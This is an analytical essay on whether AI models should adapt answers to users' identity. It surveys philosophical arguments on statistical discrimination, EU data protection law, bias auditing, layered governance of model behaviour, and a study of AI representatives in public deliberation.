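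Jo used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move between options and how far. Training reduced it from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Much of this reduction came from making the model less certain, since adjusting the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17. A model trained on questions about politics or COVID-19 also matched opinions about trust in institutions better than before, and nearly every other pairing of topics improved too. Jo attributes the largest gains to links between the topics, but did not measure how much of the improvement came from lower certainty.

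Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used data from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. Training reduced the total variation distance from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. For about a fifth of those questions, the model still produced none of the answers people had given.

Both kinds of training had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on *Family Feud* did better on that test but often cut stories short and told jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo suspects that training on very short answers taught it to stop early. A larger model, or one also trained on ordinary conversations, might avoid these problems, but Jo tested neither.

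The method needs no information about respondents, whereas *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) predicts separate shares for each combination of background attributes. But the method uses each question's totals separately, so a model can match all of them without learning which opinions tend to go together. Surveys often record each respondent's answers to many questions, and training on the totals discards the links between those answers.

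## The ethical dispute over adapting to identity

Identity predicts an individual's preferences poorly, and models often misuse it, but whether a model should ever adapt its answers to who a user is remains an open question. For example, "press the red button" doesn't help a blind person who asks how to submit a form, even if it works for everyone else.

### The case for adapting

The argument for adapting starts from the claim that a uniform model already favours some people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary RLHF as "implicit personalisation" to the few people who judge the answers. Five contractors supplied half of the training comparisons for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of an Anthropic dataset. When a user asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it put Western customs first, so someone planning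 a Hindu wedding would have to ask again to get an answer they could use.

This premise is well supported, but it does not follow that a model should adapt to each user. A developer could instead have the model describe several kinds of wedding to everyone, which requires no information about who is asking.

The next premise is that serving people equally well can require giving them different answers. Kirk and colleagues mention users with disabilities, speakers of dialects and people who learn in unusual ways. If they all get the standard answer, those it suits least have to do extra work to use it. But this argument is about needs rather than identity. A blind user and a sighted user with a broken screen need the same instructions, and to provide them the model only has to be told that the user can't see the button.

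A third premise is that some members of a group want a model to recognise their circumstances. If a Black student asks a model to consider race when it suggests universities, ignoring the request would serve the student poorly. Kirk and colleagues count this kind of control over a model's answers as a gain in users' autonomy.

These premises justify adapting to a user's needs, and to their identity when they ask for it. Anyone who defends guessing a user's identity in order to guess their needs must also show that the guesses do more good than harm.

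### Judging a person by a group average

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to a statistical fact about their group. Frederick Schauer defends much of it in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A rule that retires airline pilots at a fixed age grounds some who still fly well, but testing each pilot may be costly and unreliable, and every general rule gives the wrong result for some people.

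Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in "We Are All Different" (2011) that even a person's own record is statistical evidence, because it predicts their next choice only if people tend to keep behaving as they have. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that it also means giving weight to how people have shaped their own lives and to their ability to choose differently from others like them.

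The three philosophers disagree about why group judgements are wrong, when they are, but their views have similar consequences for a chatbot. Schauer's defence of group judgements is strongest when information about the individual is hard to get, but a chatbot can often get it by asking one question. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, the chatbot must then use the reply, and under Eidelson's, the reply has special weight because it comes from the person concerned.

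Asking is not always practical, so a model sometimes has to decide whether to act on a guess. Suppose the guess is right with probability p, a right guess brings a gain G, and a wrong one brings a loss L. Acting on it does more good than harm on average if

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong guess does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the probability p that the guess is right must exceed 75% for guessing to do more good than harm on average. A preference shared by 60% of a group is well below that threshold. If the harm and the good are equal, 60% is enough. They may be equal when the guess is about the length of an answer, but they seldom are when it involves religion or race.

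The formula does not account for who is harmed by the mistakes. Every system that relies on the same average will be wrong about a woman whose interests differ from those of most women, so she may lose repeatedly while others gain.

### Fixed labels and borrowed voices

People convert, emigrate and change their minds, but a saved attribute stays the same until somebody edits it. Kirk and colleagues discuss such risks under the name "essentialism and profiling". They worry that systems will sort people into categories without consent, and that these labels will affect how people see themselves. They approvingly cite DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which had a rule against making assumptions about the user.

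A defender can answer that a system could record only what users say about themselves, show them the record and let old entries expire. If it recorded nothing, a wheelchair user would have to mention the wheelchair every time they planned a trip. This is a good answer for facts users state, but it doesn't help with inferred traits, because users can't correct entries they don't know about.

Another objection concerns models that speak for a group. If a city asks a model what disabled residents want from a new tram stop, the model replaces a disabled resident who could have been consulted, and it may describe the group as outsiders do. But sometimes the realistic alternative is no consultation at all. A designer who uses a model late at night to check a form for obvious barriers, for example, is not displacing anyone. This defence is sound when the model's answer leads to a conversation with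 the people concerned, but much weaker when the answer replaces that conversation.

### Quality, privacy and existing views

Adaptation could also make service less equal. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that it may mainly benefit users with technical skills. Kirk and colleagues add that personalisation depends on unpaid feedback, and people whom the default serves badly have the most feedback to give. An adapted answer can itself be worse, for example if a model gives one group less ambitious advice.

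A model that doesn't adapt to identity also serves people unequally, so the fair comparison is between each group's results with and without adaptation, which developers can measure. They can also set a minimum standard: a user's identity may change an answer's examples and order, but not its facts or warnings. They would have to enforce this standard, because a saved preference for short answers has already led some models to omit important warnings.

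Personalisation requires personal data, and users may share more of it with a chatbot that seems to know them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long survey they had filled in. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. However, people with a personalised model differed in how they shared information and sought advice. The results support the worry about privacy more than the worry about attachment, though five days is short compared with years of using an assistant.

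A developer can reduce the loss of privacy by using only what the user says in the current conversation. A blind user, for example, doesn't need a permanent profile to get usable instructions, but must mention their blindness again next time.

Kirk and colleagues also fear that a model will confirm the opinions it learns from a user, and that millions of such models could divide a society into echo chambers. Much of their evidence comes from social media and recommender systems. Research on persuasion suggests that demographic data adds little to a model's influence. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring political arguments to a person's demographics or initial attitude had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues, however, found that messages matched to psychological profiles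 were clearly more persuasive than untailored ones. Neither result shows whether users will stop encountering views they don't hold.

Defenders of adapting to identity usually argue that adults may choose their own sources, as they choose newspapers. But a newspaper's readers usually know its slant and can compare it with a rival's, while a personalised answer has only one reader, who never sees the alternatives. Kirk and colleagues offer a better response by separating cultural references from balance. A user can want examples from their own culture and still want a fair account of opposing views.

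### Four cases

Much of the dispute is about whether an identity attribute is relevant to the answer, whether the user stated it, and whether the user can see and reverse its effect.

| Request | Is the attribute relevant? | Did the user state it? | Can the user see and reverse its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right dose of a sleeping pill | Yes, for a medical reason | Often not, but the model can ask | Yes, if the answer gives the dose for each sex |
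| A halal recipe | Yes | The user stated the need | Yes |
| Today's political news | Not to what happened | Sometimes | Not if the model omits stories |
| Which jobs to apply for | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not if the model omits options |

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of zolpidem, a sleeping drug, for women, because their bodies clear it more slowly on average. In trials, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough in their blood to impair driving eight hours after the old standard dose. The new recommendation therefore applies a group average to the other 85% of women. It is still reasonable, because starting with too low a dose is much less harmful than a car crash. Sex is a proxy here for how fast a person's body clears the drug, which few users know. A model can avoid guessing the user's sex by giving both doses and explaining why they differ.

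A request for a halal recipe is the easiest case, provided the model does only what was asked. Muslims disagree about some ingredients, so the model should point out the disputed ones and let the user decide. It should not record that the user is Muslim, since the user may be cooking for a Muslim guest. If a model dropped pork from its recipes because of a user's name, it would be acting on an unstated and possibly irrelevant trait, and the user might never notice.

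For political news, even a stated identity justifies little adaptation. Suppose a user says she is a conservative and asks what happened in parliament today. Her politics may affect which stories interest her, but not what happened. She knows what she is getting if she asks for conservative commentary, but if the model leaves out a story that embarrasses her party, she cannot see the omission and so cannot reverse it. Kirk and colleagues suggest, as one example of a sensible requirement, that personalised models should still present several viewpoints on contentious topics.

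Career advice is a harder case. A woman returning to work after having children may mention them because they limit her hours. Her hours are relevant, and so is information about parental leave, which she can ignore if she doesn't need it, but being a mother is not a reason to leave management jobs off the list. Adding information is usually safer than removing options, because the user can see what the model added.

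An attribute can also help predict an outcome without justifying different advice. Employers may offer a woman less than a man for the same job. An honest answer may mention this if she asks what offer to expect, but advising her to request a lower salary would help preserve the gap. Researchers found small differences in salary advice after real conversations, but even a small reduction needs a better reason than the user's demographic group.

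### What European data protection law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age, gender and income count as ordinary personal data, although other laws restrict discrimination by age and sex.

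Inferred traits can count as sensitive data under EU law. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer it from the name. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

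By this reasoning, a saved note that a user is "probably Muslim" would very likely be special-category data, even if the guess is wrong. It is much less clear how the law applies to a guess that exists only in a model's activations during one conversation.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would have limited the special categories of data to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have excluded many inferences. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal, and the chair of the EU's data protection board was relieved, according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025).

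The proposal also contains an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. Barczentewicz (2026), a critic who wants looser rules, describes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* how member states had narrowed the exception by May 2026 so that it would cover only "incidental and residual" data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and erase any they found. If they could not reasonably erase it, they would have to protect it against further use, including inference. The exception would not cover data collected through users' prompts, so it would not help a company that wanted to build profiles from conversations.

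None of this is law yet, so the existing rules on special categories still apply in late 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. Their text keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and its camps still disagreed widely in early October, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

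### Auditing without knowing who people are

Strict privacy can prevent a company from detecting unequal treatment, because a company that knows nothing about its users' identities cannot tell whether it treats some groups worse. Suppose a chatbot omits an important warning for 15% of users in one minority and 10% of other users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor needs nearly 700 conversations from each group. If the minority makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 70,000 conversations to include enough of its members, and the auditor would still have to know which users they were.

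EU law now allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process special-category data to detect and correct bias, under Article 4a of the AI Act (marked-up text by Osborne Clarke, 2026). For systems outside the Act's high-risk class, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

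The condition about synthetic data matters for chatbots because auditors often test them with invented users. The results can be contradictory depending on whether a name, a dialect or an explicit note signals the user's race, which gives auditors a reason to ask for real data. Collecting it from volunteers who report their own attributes is less intrusive, but volunteers may differ from other users.

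Some legislators object to the permission. Barczentewicz quotes Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the GDPR reform, who warned that letting AI systems process sensitive data for this purpose would end the GDPR's "technological neutrality". Article 4a also permits audits but doesn't require them for systems outside the high-risk class, so a company can avoid learning what an audit of such a system would find.

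### Who should set the bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control:

1. National or international law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, for example on terrorist content. The company that provides the model must implement them.
2. The model's provider, or a company that builds a product on it, adds its own restrictions and requirements.
3. Users choose what they like within those limits.

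A lower tier cannot override a higher one. A user could ask for a sarcastic assistant, but not for one that gives advice on making bombs. Article 5 of the AI Act is another example of the top tier. It bans systems that seriously harm people by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

The scheme makes responsibility clear, but it leaves most of the contested choices to companies in the second tier. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models might express different political views "within the limits of liberal democratic values". People disagree about where those limits lie, and the provider of a widely used model would set them for every product built on it.

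AI companies' policies have a similar structure. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is meant to help models understand people's intentions and values where instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new passage explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. How a model applies this passage matters a great deal for identity, because remembering that a user wants halal recipes is useful, but inferring her political views from that preference would be profiling.

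Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, the company also sets outer limits within which businesses and then users can adjust the model's behaviour. On contested political questions, Claude should, under the constitution, give balanced information and, by default, not volunteer opinions.

A company can change policies like these quickly and apply them consistently across a product, and publishing them exposes them to criticism. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases, which is a serious weakness in guidance on contested values. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape". Criticism is one way to shape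 a policy, though the company decides whether to act on it.

### AI representatives in public deliberation

Public procedures would give people outside the companies a more direct say, but they take time, and few people can attend many meetings about technical rules. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI representatives could help in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind. Each representative interviews one person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other representatives, so it doesn't have to guess them from the person's demographic group.

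The study's 746 American participants helped to divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, using mock interviews for the other four people.

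Participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the representative about as fair as speaking for themselves, and fairer than the single AI. According to the study's summary, representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches only the questionnaire given after each process, which was one of three satisfaction measures. The share was about 53% on the ten-point scale and about 40% for ratings made during the process.

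Participants generally agreed that their representatives had described their opinions accurately. Some were unhappy with how the agents argued, and one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Taking part also changed people's own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. These changes may be a benefit of deliberation, but machines did all the persuading.

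Anthis and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions to examine whose preferences shaped the final budget. They measured influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between a person's preferred budget and the final one. If someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the distance is 20 and the score is 80. Simulated people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and those built on Claude Opus 5 had more than those built on four other companies' models.

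These effects are a problem for fairness, because people who write better instructions or can afford a better model could gain more say. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of this kind. The organisers of a real procedure could give everybody the same model and speaking allowance, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

AI representatives may also agree too easily. When the researchers first had agents draft written policies, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because all the agents were satisfied, so the researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. No participant deliberated with another human, so the study shows how people feel about being represented among machines, but not whether a group of people would reach the same decision. Participants split evenly when asked to compare representatives with a discussion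 among humans. Anthis and colleagues recommend using representatives to supplement human participation, not replace it.

### Whether preferences are the right basis

All these proposals try to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a record of choices leaves out the reasons behind them. Preferences also change, and they adapt to what seems available. The mother looking for work may ask only for modest jobs because employers have taught her to expect nothing better. A model that gave her exactly what she asked for would help limit her to those jobs.

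Adding up preferences also doesn't produce a standard that everyone has reason to accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Those answers don't establish whether such a model would be right once legal and moral considerations are taken into account.

They propose to align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant does not assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, leaves room for their values to change, and respects other people's interests. It might show the mother the modest jobs she asked for, mention better ones and leave the decision to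 her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF already works partly in this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they would want for themselves.

A defender of preferences can reply that people also disagree about role standards, including whether a good assistant should question a modest request or simply carry it out. Any negotiation over these standards has to find out what the parties think, and if they fail to agree, someone must still choose a rule for combining their judgements. There is also a risk of paternalism, since a model that treats a woman's stated wish as a product of her circumstances may be stereotyping her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they treat how to help given those preferences as a separate question.
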